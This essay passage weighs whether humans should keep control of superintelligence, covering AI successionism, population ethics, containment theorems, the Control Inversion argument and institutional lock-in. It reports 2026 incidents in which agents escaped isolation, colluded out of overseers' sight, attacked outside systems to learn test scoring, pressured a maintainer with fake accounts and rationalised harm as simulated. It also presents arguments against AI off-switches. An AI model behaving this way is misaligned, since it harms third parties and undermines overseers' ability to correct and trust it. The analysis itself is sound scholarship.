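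This strategy works only if failures do limited damage. Suppose a society runs a thousand experiments a year, each costing a millionth of its income, and one of them succeeds and raises its income by 1%. The experiments cost 0.1% of income, so they pay for themselves ten times over in the first year. Now suppose each experiment also has a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. After a century, and 100,000 experiments, the chance that anyone is still alive is about 37%. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves warn that individuals can now build lethal organisms with modest resources, which is an experiment of this kind. Life as a whole has thrived on failure, but most species have died out, and humanity is only one species.

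A plural world would therefore need something to stop the catastrophic experiments and leave the others alone. A superintelligence under human control could do this, so the ideals of plurality and human control are less opposed than they seem. Goertzel comes close to accepting this when he defends his proposal for a temporary AI nanny in the same review. Human control also does not require fixed goals, so his criticism applies mainly to a guardian and hardly at all to a corrigible servant.

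Open-ended minds also bring back the danger that fixed goals were supposed to remove. Goertzel writes that such a mind may abandon "a long-cherished goal seemingly all of a sudden". An AI that had the goal of leaving people alone might therefore abandon it. Goertzel hopes to build AIs that are cooperative by nature, and his intuition is that they would be less likely to misread what people want.

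### The case for AI successors

Goertzel describes a dilemma from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Human brains use very little of the computing power that their matter could provide. A combined system of people and machines must therefore either limit its machine part to keep it in balance with the human part, or let it grow until the human part hardly counts. Keeping people in control requires the limit, so on this view a controlled superintelligence is stagnant by design. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicts that people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them will fight a war over this choice, killing billions.

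Some people would gladly let machines keep advancing. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and later wrote that people should give them every advantage and bow out once they had nothing more to contribute. Critics call this position AI successionism. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition of successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it, even if humanity went extinct as a result.

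The best argument for AI successors starts from moral status. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that future AI systems will probably be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, it would be arbitrary to care less about them because they run on silicon instead of carbon or came from deep learning instead of natural selection. Those differences wouldn't justify treating them as property either.

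There is also no reason to think that human minds are the best that physics allows. A mouse can't enjoy a novel, and there may be experiences equally far beyond people. If some early ape had been able to halt evolution to keep apes in charge, few people today would think it should have done so. A humanity that kept control for a billion years might be making the same mistake. This part of the stagnation objection supports the successionist case most strongly, because it suggests that something valuable would be lost under human control even if everything goes well.

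Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is coming in any case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so superintelligence will follow.
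4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs or AI-augmented people will take over, and he thinks we should be proud of it. Animals, plants and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A designer who does understand intelligence can change it faster and in more directions, and can design things that design others. Sutton counts this as one of the four great stages of the universe. In a talk abstract in *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

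Sutton says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. If they are offspring, he asks, why would we insist on an off button? Parents don't want one for their children. He sees nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues that the purpose of AI development should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, as Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports. He considers a successor worthy only if it is conscious and keeps developing new abilities and experiences, so a machine that merely defeated humanity wouldn't qualify.

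Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, told the Journal that the few people who believe humans should make way for AI hold positions of great influence. One of them may be Google's co-founder Larry Page. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. In October 2026, Musk wrote that taking superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and has no role after that.) Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. The milder view that people should live under a benevolent AI seems more common. Teslo reports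 that many people in San Francisco consider it one of the better outcomes.

Sutton's fourth step is the weakest, because the cleverest people in a country are rarely the most powerful. After a talk by Sutton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to equating intelligence with dominance, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* The gap in intelligence between people and a superintelligence would be much larger than any gap among people, so Sutton may still be right about the long run. But an inevitable outcome can still be bad, and Sutton accepts that some forms of succession would be worse than others.

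His contrast between replication and design also doesn't fit the AI that companies build now. Engineers train neural networks without understanding how the results work, which is more like breeding animals than designing machines. If succession happened soon, people would be giving control of the world to minds they didn't understand.

### What successors might lack

Scott Alexander tells two stories about AI successors in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the first, AIs live peacefully with people for a while, then leave to colonise the galaxy. They have hopes, political quarrels and monuments to great robots of the past. Their art would baffle us, as *Ulysses* would have baffled a caveman, but it is still art. In the second, an AI has the single goal of making paperclips, so it kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, it has no art,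 and it destroys every record of human history because the records contain useful atoms. Alexander expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

He doubts that several of the things people value would survive automatically:

- Consciousness may come with any sufficiently complex information processing, but it may also belong to only a few kinds of mind. If the successors weren't conscious, all the value in the universe might disappear, however clever they were.
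- Individuality may be useless to AIs. Millions of copies of one model might work together more like a hive than a nation.
- Art may depend on people's wish to impress each other, and music may be an accident of how the human brain works. Some science would survive, because even a paperclip-maker needs physics, but philosophy might not.

So replacing people does not prevent stagnation. The paperclip-maker never changes its goal, does the same thing for billions of years, and makes nothing useful to anyone. All three claims in the stagnation objection are true of its world, to a far greater degree than they could be in a world with people.

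Patel made a related point to Sutton, that calling AIs our descendants doesn't show that we should welcome them. The Nazis were human, and people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hardly be happy to hand over power. Patel thinks people should treat AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning their lives for them. Sutton doubted that there are any universal values to teach, but parents teach children not to lie without first settling what morality is.

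A successionist can reply that a reasonable chance of the successors being conscious is enough, because their future could be so large. But the size of that future is also a reason to wait. If its value is spread evenly over a billion years, a thousand-year delay loses a millionth of it. The delay would be worth it if it raised the chance of good successors by more than one in a million, and a thousand years of research on consciousness would surely do that.

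### Whether anyone has agreed

Even excellent successors would have no right to kill people. Alexander imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to take the Earth and wipe out humanity. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. If people found a way to defeat them, almost everyone, probably including Page, would want to use it. Alexander doesn't think this is prejudice against aliens, any more than Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and being inferior in other ways doesn't cancel them.

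Sutton would probably agree, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary. But he also argued that most people have little influence over anything important, such as who controls nuclear weapons. Their lack of control doesn't mean they have consented to a nuclear war. Sutton also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, but that applies at least as well to a few AI developers who create humanity's replacement.

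Under voluntary succession, people who liked the idea could build successors and send them to other stars, or have no children themselves, while everyone else went on living on Earth and nobody had to die early. But the people who stayed behind would have to trust the successors to leave them alone, even a thousand years later. Alexander argues that creating successors we can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making them trustworthy enough to decide humanity's fate. If so, someone who wants worthy successors should want people to keep control until that work is done.

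Torres thinks the debate about AI successors hides a more popular idea, that people should become posthuman by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Supporters of this idea often reject AI successors but still expect ordinary humans to disappear. Their approach has an advantage on consent, since each person could decide whether to change. However, merged minds may not keep up with machines, and Alexander points to chess as a precedent. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing to the team.

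### Whether stagnation is better than extinction

The choice between a static human world and a risky, open future depends partly on how bad human extinction would be. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction into three positions.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, which may involve suffering and early death. These views imply that nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last people died peacefully of old age. Torres mostly holds this view. On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is also bad, because of what the world would lack. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took such a view when he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be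 better than carrying on, although most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

The total view, which judges an outcome by adding up the value of all the lives in it, is the further-loss view that treats stagnation most harshly. Suppose humanity never leaves the Earth and never changes, but lasts for a billion years, or ten million centuries, with ten billion lives in each:

10¹⁰ lives per century × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁷ lives

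Bostrom estimates that a civilisation which spread through space could perform at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject. That allows 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ per second over a hundred years. If all these lives are worth living, the main outcomes compare as follows.

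| Outcome | Future lives, human or artificial | People alive now |
|---|---|---|
| People live on a static Earth | 10¹⁷ | Live out their lives |
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces them | None | 8 billion die early |
| Conscious successors kill everyone and spread | 10⁵⁸ | 8 billion die early |
| Conscious successors spread and leave people alone | 10⁵⁸ | Live out their lives |

On the total view, the static Earth achieves one part in 10⁴¹ of what was possible. This is better than extinction, but both are almost complete failures compared with the other two outcomes. Successors who killed everyone would be vastly better than a static Earth, because eight billion early deaths are negligible compared with 10⁵⁸ lives. The total view even implies that we should give up the static Earth for a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of killing everyone for nothing, because the remaining one in a million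 chance of 10⁵⁸ lives is worth 10⁵² lives on average.

A view that counts only people who already exist reverses this ranking. On that view, a static Earth is a good outcome, and successors who kill everyone are no better than extinction without successors. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which no number of future lives can make up for. The two views disagree because the total view counts a happy life that never begins as a loss, while the other holds that there is nobody for whom it is a loss.

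Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, slaughter is acceptable if the killers are numerous and happy enough. Doubts about whether emulated people are conscious hardly change this, since even a 1% chance that they are leaves an expected 10⁵⁶ lives. There is reason to distrust a method in which large enough numbers can outweigh any doubt. But if only existing people count, there is no objection to a plan that makes them comfortable and their descendants wretched, or to frozen values that oppress people born in a thousand years.

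A more plausible version counts everyone who will exist, but doesn't treat failing to create a happy person as a loss. On this version, a static world could be much better or much worse than a peaceful extinction. If its permanent institutions included slavery, that would affect 10¹⁷ people.

Counting only existing people also doesn't always favour caution. Goertzel points out that it matters a great deal to him whether a beneficial superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2300, because he would probably live to benefit only from the first, while the difference may matter little for humanity. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of everyone alive, die each year. If a superintelligence could have saved them all, someone who counted only existing people might accept up to a 0.75% risk of extinction to get it a year earlier.

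Stagnation is less bad on other further-loss views than on the total view. Some supporters of these views regret extinction because it would leave science unfinished, destroy art and the memory of the dead, or remove the only beings known to act for moral reasons. A static Earth would keep the art, the memories and the moral beings, and science might continue too if the stagnation affected only institutions.

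Pro-extinctionists would disagree among themselves. Those who argue from the amount of poverty, disease and violence in the world would have less to object to if a superintelligence had ended all three. The philosopher David Benatar would be harder to satisfy, because he thinks any pain in a life counts against starting it, while someone who never exists is not harmed by missing out on pleasure. Arthur Schopenhauer, who inspired some of the early pro-extinctionists, believed that life swings between need and boredom. A machine that abolished need would leave the boredom, so the second claim in the stagnation objection matters especially to anyone who shares his outlook.

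All of these comparisons assume that stagnation is as permanent as extinction, but people in a static world might one day start to change it. If there were even a one in a million chance of that leading to Bostrom's larger future, the total view would value the static world at an expected 10⁵² lives, nearly all of them from the chance that stagnation would end. Someone who cares about the total and someone who cares only about people alive now could then agree that a static world is far better than extinction, but they would still disagree about how much risk to take to avoid stagnation.

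## Whether people could control a superintelligence

The stagnation objection matters only if people can control a superintelligence, and many who expect extinction think they can't. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records twelve speakers who argued that machines with the wrong goals would destroy humanity. Four speakers gave a different reason for pessimism, that people can't control or bargain with a being smart enough to predict and exploit them.

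Optimists can reply that people build the machines, provide their infrastructure and make the laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this but adds that people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the system.

### The "Control Inversion" argument

Aguirre, who wants governments to limit AI to tools, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that nobody could meaningfully control a superintelligence built in the current way, and that power would pass from people to the machine. *Control Inversion* defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries for its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

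Part of the argument is that people would be in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and their initial restrictions on it would fail. This assumes that the machine would pursue something people would forbid, so it is only as strong as MIRI's premise about training. But Aguirre thinks control would fail even over a perfectly aligned machine, because it would think too fast, too deeply and about matters too complex for people to supervise it meaningfully. Competition would weaken control further by pushing companies to delegate more and supervise less.

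Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does ten working weeks (400 hours) of work. A one-hour meeting takes more than a working week of company time. The staff may be loyal, but they have decisions to make and can't wait. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that they find well-meaning ways to work around the boss, until the company more or less runs itself. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies Aguirre is warning about, and finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

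One defence against a superintelligence is to make some actions impossible without human approval. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates agents that must test their ideas in the physical world and get authorisation at institutional chokepoints. The chokepoints reduce the advantage of the most intelligent agents most, because waiting takes up a larger share of their time. Suppose a project takes people 100 days of work and 10 days of waiting for approvals. An AI that works 100 times as fast needs one day of work but still waits 10 days, so it finishes only ten times faster, in 11 days instead of 110.

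The same numbers also support Aguirre. Waiting for approvals takes up 9% of the project when people do the work and 91% when the AI does it. A company that used the AI and skipped the approvals would finish in one day, eleven times faster than a rival that kept them. So chokepoints can hold back a superintelligence, but the more capable it is, the more its owners gain by removing them. Chokepoints would be least likely to be removed if a single authority imposed them on everyone.

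Aguirre concedes that there might be a technical route to a controlled superintelligence. Engineers would use formally verified systems, which have been mathematically proved to have certain properties, and would increase their capability gradually and with extreme care. This would also require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". A proof answers part of the argument from speed. A supervisor fifty times slower than the machine can't check its decisions one by one, but if engineers have proved that the machine can't exceed some limit, the limit holds however fast it runs.

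### The containment theorem

Some computer scientists doubt that such proofs are possible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in a journal in 2021, they prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

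1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Pick any program, and ask whether it ever finishes.
3. Write a new program that runs the first one in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and does something harmful if the first one finishes.
4. The new program does harm if the first one finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
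5. Give the new program to the harm-checker. The answer reveals whether the first program finishes.

The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a more direct version in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If a perfect alignment-checker existed, someone could build an AI system that contained a copy of it. The system would run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the prediction would always be wrong.

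Even a short program can be extremely hard to check for safety. For example, a program of a few lines could search the positive whole numbers for a solution to xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with *n* greater than 2, and launch a missile if it finds one. To know that the program is safe, you have to know that there is no solution. That is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. People have known since the 1990s that this program is safe.

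The theorem rules out a method that works for every program. Engineers only need a proof about one program, and they can design that program to make the proof easier. They can also use a cautious checker that answers either "safe" or "not proved", and run only the programs it marks "safe". Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but the theorem only rules out a checker that never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one.

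The theorem also has little to do with superintelligence in particular. It is closely related to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also uses. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. For instance, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints the letter A, but people can still write programs that they know will never print it.

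Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When their paper came out, about forty machines with five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each remaining five-state machine stops. There is still no method that works for machines of every size, but the cases in the example turned out to be solvable.

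Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that people can choose which program to run. They answer that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a programming language that can express any computation and would take the state of the whole world as its input. The point about the language is weak, because engineers have verified the core of the seL4 operating system, which is written in C, a language of that kind. Their point about the world is much stronger, because proving that a program will never harm people would require a mathematical description of people, of harm, and of everything the program's actions might cause.

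Melo and colleagues are more hopeful about systems built from parts that engineers have already proved to be aligned. They note that a simple neural network with a fixed input size always finishes, so one could in principle test it on every possible input. But an input of 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take 2⁸⁰⁰ values, or about 10²⁴¹, which is too many to test. A method that needs less computation is to have a second program judge each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default.

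This works only if someone can write the judge, which requires the same missing description of harm. It also becomes less reliable when the model works as an agent, running repeatedly and acting on its own results. The agent may never finish, and the judge could approve every step but miss the harm the steps do together. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps, which would also limit how much useful work it could do.

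The theorem therefore shouldn't change anyone's view very much. The paper presenting it acknowledges that people use phones without a formal guarantee of safety, and that computability theory can't establish whether a superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense.

### The incidents of 2026

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to systems much weaker than a superintelligence. AI companies had several opportunities to observe this in 2026.

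The largest incident took place during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. AI agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, although OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test what they could do.

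Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) points out that coordinating let the agents pursue goals that none could have reached alone. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, which is far from wanting to take over the world. But they gained unauthorised access in pursuit of a narrow goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

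In July the UK AI Security Institute also found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that this did no real-world harm. Out-of-scope actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs across seven models (Lagonsin, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

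The institute's later findings are more worrying than the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

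Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In July the company explained its early findings mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

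People can't simply read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which relies on that reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises the same doubt about OpenAI's monitoring, though OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

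These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its models also stayed within their assigned tasks, did not try to hide the evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. But a superintelligence would need to succeed only once. Anthropic also had to use Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious, which were far too many for people to read.

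### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

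Both sides can cite this as evidence. A leading company stopped valuable work at what it called great cost, although competition is supposed to make such pauses impossible. But the stop mechanism failed when people needed it. Altman said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

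The response times give a rough idea of how much speed would weaken these safeguards. OpenAI's August procedure aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and gives them another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity. A system working at fifty times human speed would do 50 hours of work in that hour. At 10,000 times human speed, as in MIRI's example, it would do almost fourteen months of work. Since the September incident, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster, but at 10,000 times human speed it still allows four days of work, in addition to any done before someone gives the order.

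Failures to control weak systems are usually better evidence about a superintelligence than successes are. A superintelligence could probably get past any safeguard that a weaker system gets past, but a safeguard that stops the weaker system may not stop a superintelligence. The safeguards in these incidents were poor, however. Testers had switched some off or left internet access on, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for Aguirre's claim that companies under pressure are careless than for the claim that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

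### The evidence for control

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

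The proofs cover ordinary software, and nobody has proved anything comparable about the goals of a large neural network. They could still help contain a superintelligence, which will run on operating systems and networks and could escape through bugs in them. They also make Aguirre's slow path seem less demanding than it did in 2025.

Finding a formal proof can take enormous intelligence, but a simple program can check it by confirming that each step follows from the ones before. People could therefore use a proof written by a machine they didn't trust, provided they understood exactly what it proved. Of the optimists' arguments, this one applies best to a superintelligence. However, the machine might still persuade its operators to let it out.

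Newer Claude models also behave better, at least in simulations. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement. But the newer models also said more often that they were in a test, so they may just have become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about which explanation is right.

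If the improvement comes from training, it shows that developers can reduce a dangerous behaviour once they know about it. If the model is instead recognising tests, the improvement is evidence that people could not control a superintelligence, which would presumably recognise every test. A 30% rate is also still high, because a model with a 30% chance of attacking at each of ten independent opportunities has a 97% chance of attacking at least once. Even with a 1% chance each time, it would probably attack within the first 70 opportunities.

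A monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words should be harder to persuade. OpenAI's new system starts with such detectors, which pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, has had some success translating internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. However, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) warns that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. When Anthropic used interpretability to test whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements, the results only "weakly suggested" that it sometimes might not.

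These tools are useful for current models, whose concepts mostly come from human writing. It is unclear whether they would work on a superintelligence, which might have thoughts that no short text could convey. The monitors could improve along with the models, and OpenAI expects AI to soon do most of its security work. That would solve the problem of speed, but people would then have to trust the monitors.

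### What would change people's minds

Pessimists should become more hopeful if weak supervisors could reliably control much stronger systems that were trying to escape. Researchers could train a model to sabotage its work, have a much less capable model and a few people watch it, and measure how often they caught it. They could then repeat the experiment with a wider gap in capability. If the supervisors still caught close to 100% of the sabotage as the gap grew, Aguirre's claim that differences in speed and depth make control meaningless would look doubtful. A working design for a corrigible machine would also help, since according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that problem is still open.

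To answer the argument about incentives, companies would have to keep expensive safeguards for years while their rivals profited from dropping theirs. OpenAI's pauses are a small start. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it, but admits it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

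Optimists should worry if control fails under good conditions. Suppose a company had isolated a model properly, switched on every safeguard, and monitored both the model's words and its internal activity. If the model still escaped, or concealed a goal for months, that one case would be stronger evidence against optimism than all the incidents of 2026. The same would be true if monitors caught a smaller share of bad behaviour with each generation of models, despite serious efforts to improve the monitors.

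The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the fundamental issue is how much power a superintelligence confers, whether on its user or on itself. Even a completely obedient one could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen adds that much work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If that is right, a breakthrough in control could make the world more dangerous by convincing companies that it was safe to build a superintelligence and sell access to it.

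## Whether values and institutions would freeze

The first claim in the stagnation objection is that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to freeze values and institutions. Many societies have changed little for centuries even without such a machine.

### Static and dynamic societies

The physicist David Deutsch divides societies into static and dynamic ones. In a static society, wars and famines happen and kings die, but people grow old with the same morals, tools and way of life that they grew up with. In *The Evolution of Culture*, written in 1994, Deutsch (2023) claims that almost every long-lived society has been static and that the modern West is the only lasting exception.

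Deutsch thinks a society that stays the same for centuries needs explaining, because ideas change easily as people pass them on. Learners can't copy an idea directly from another person's brain, so they have to work it out from what others say and do, and they may improve it on the way. If a farmer finds a slightly easier way to grow food, the neighbours will want to know, and their own improvements will lead to others. A static society must have some way of stopping this. Deutsch argues that inquisitors and secret police can't do it alone, because it is very difficult and expensive to suppress an idea once somebody has had it. Static societies mostly prevent new ideas by bringing up children in ways that disable their creativity, and inquisitors deal with the few people who have new ideas anyway.

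In a dynamic society, ideas last because people criticise them and still find them useful, and this leads to more change. People who understand that a fruit is poisonous, rather than just obeying a taboo against eating it, may use it as a weapon or a medicine.

Deutsch probably exaggerates how static the past was, and the theory about childhood is speculative. The point about how much effort it takes to police ideas is more useful. If keeping a society static has always taken too much policing, a superintelligence that could do the work tirelessly and with little effort would remove the obstacle. It could let people think and write whatever they liked, and step in only when somebody tried to change how the society worked. Such a society could have many inventive people without their ideas ever changing how they were governed.

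Deutsch (2019) would doubt that values and institutions could stay frozen. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that a machine capable of general thought must be free to consider any idea, including disobedience, and that nobody can prove in advance what it will never think. He expects a mind that its makers force into a single purpose to cope badly with unforeseen problems, and he calls an open society "the only stable kind of society". But he also describes hundreds of thousands of years of prehistory in which hardly anything changed, which suggests that a static society can last a very long time if no dynamic one competes with it.

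### How to make an institution last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how AI could freeze a society. The paper uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that AGI, even without superintelligence, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

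In their terms, a feature of the future is locked in at some date if it was quite uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature could be as narrow as a ban on one kind of weapon or as broad as the values of everyone in power.

The founders of such an institution would first have to preserve their values. This has always been hard, because writing records so little of what people think. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never saw. Future founders could leave behind emulations of their own brains, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them, and later generations could ask these minds new questions. Computers could keep the files intact by storing extra data that lets them detect and repair small errors, and copies on several continents would survive any local disaster. Finnveden and colleagues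 cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate an institution would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years, and machines that needed neither food nor sunlight would have a much better chance.

The institution also needs machines that act on those values. That requires a solution to the alignment problem, but a fairly easy version of it. The machines only have to be about as capable as people, and they needn't keep up with less careful rivals, because a dominant institution could ban the rivals. Even so, a machine that keeps learning may change. Its values may be tangled up with everything else it knows, as people's seem to be, so new experiences could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

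- Reset working systems often to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested.
- For important decisions, start up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know.
- Have systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
- Put the same question to many copies and follow the majority.

If an argument kept changing the machines' conclusions, the institution could keep them from encountering it. An extremely cautious institution might ban philosophy, and then new technology, to prevent situations its founders hadn't considered. Frozen values would then have produced a static society. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely if necessary.

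Finally, the institution has to defend itself. If it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and loyal machines do all the essential work, nobody can hurt it by going on strike. It could even assign an AI to watch each person full time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, this would fall to 7%.

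Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival or leaving for space. People might even keep the right to vote, as long as they couldn't win a revolution. The institution could still lose to aliens, but it probably wouldn't meet any for billions of years.

### Outvoting the machines that drift

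The majority vote works surprisingly well. Suppose an institution puts each decision to five copies of a system, and each copy has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three errors is

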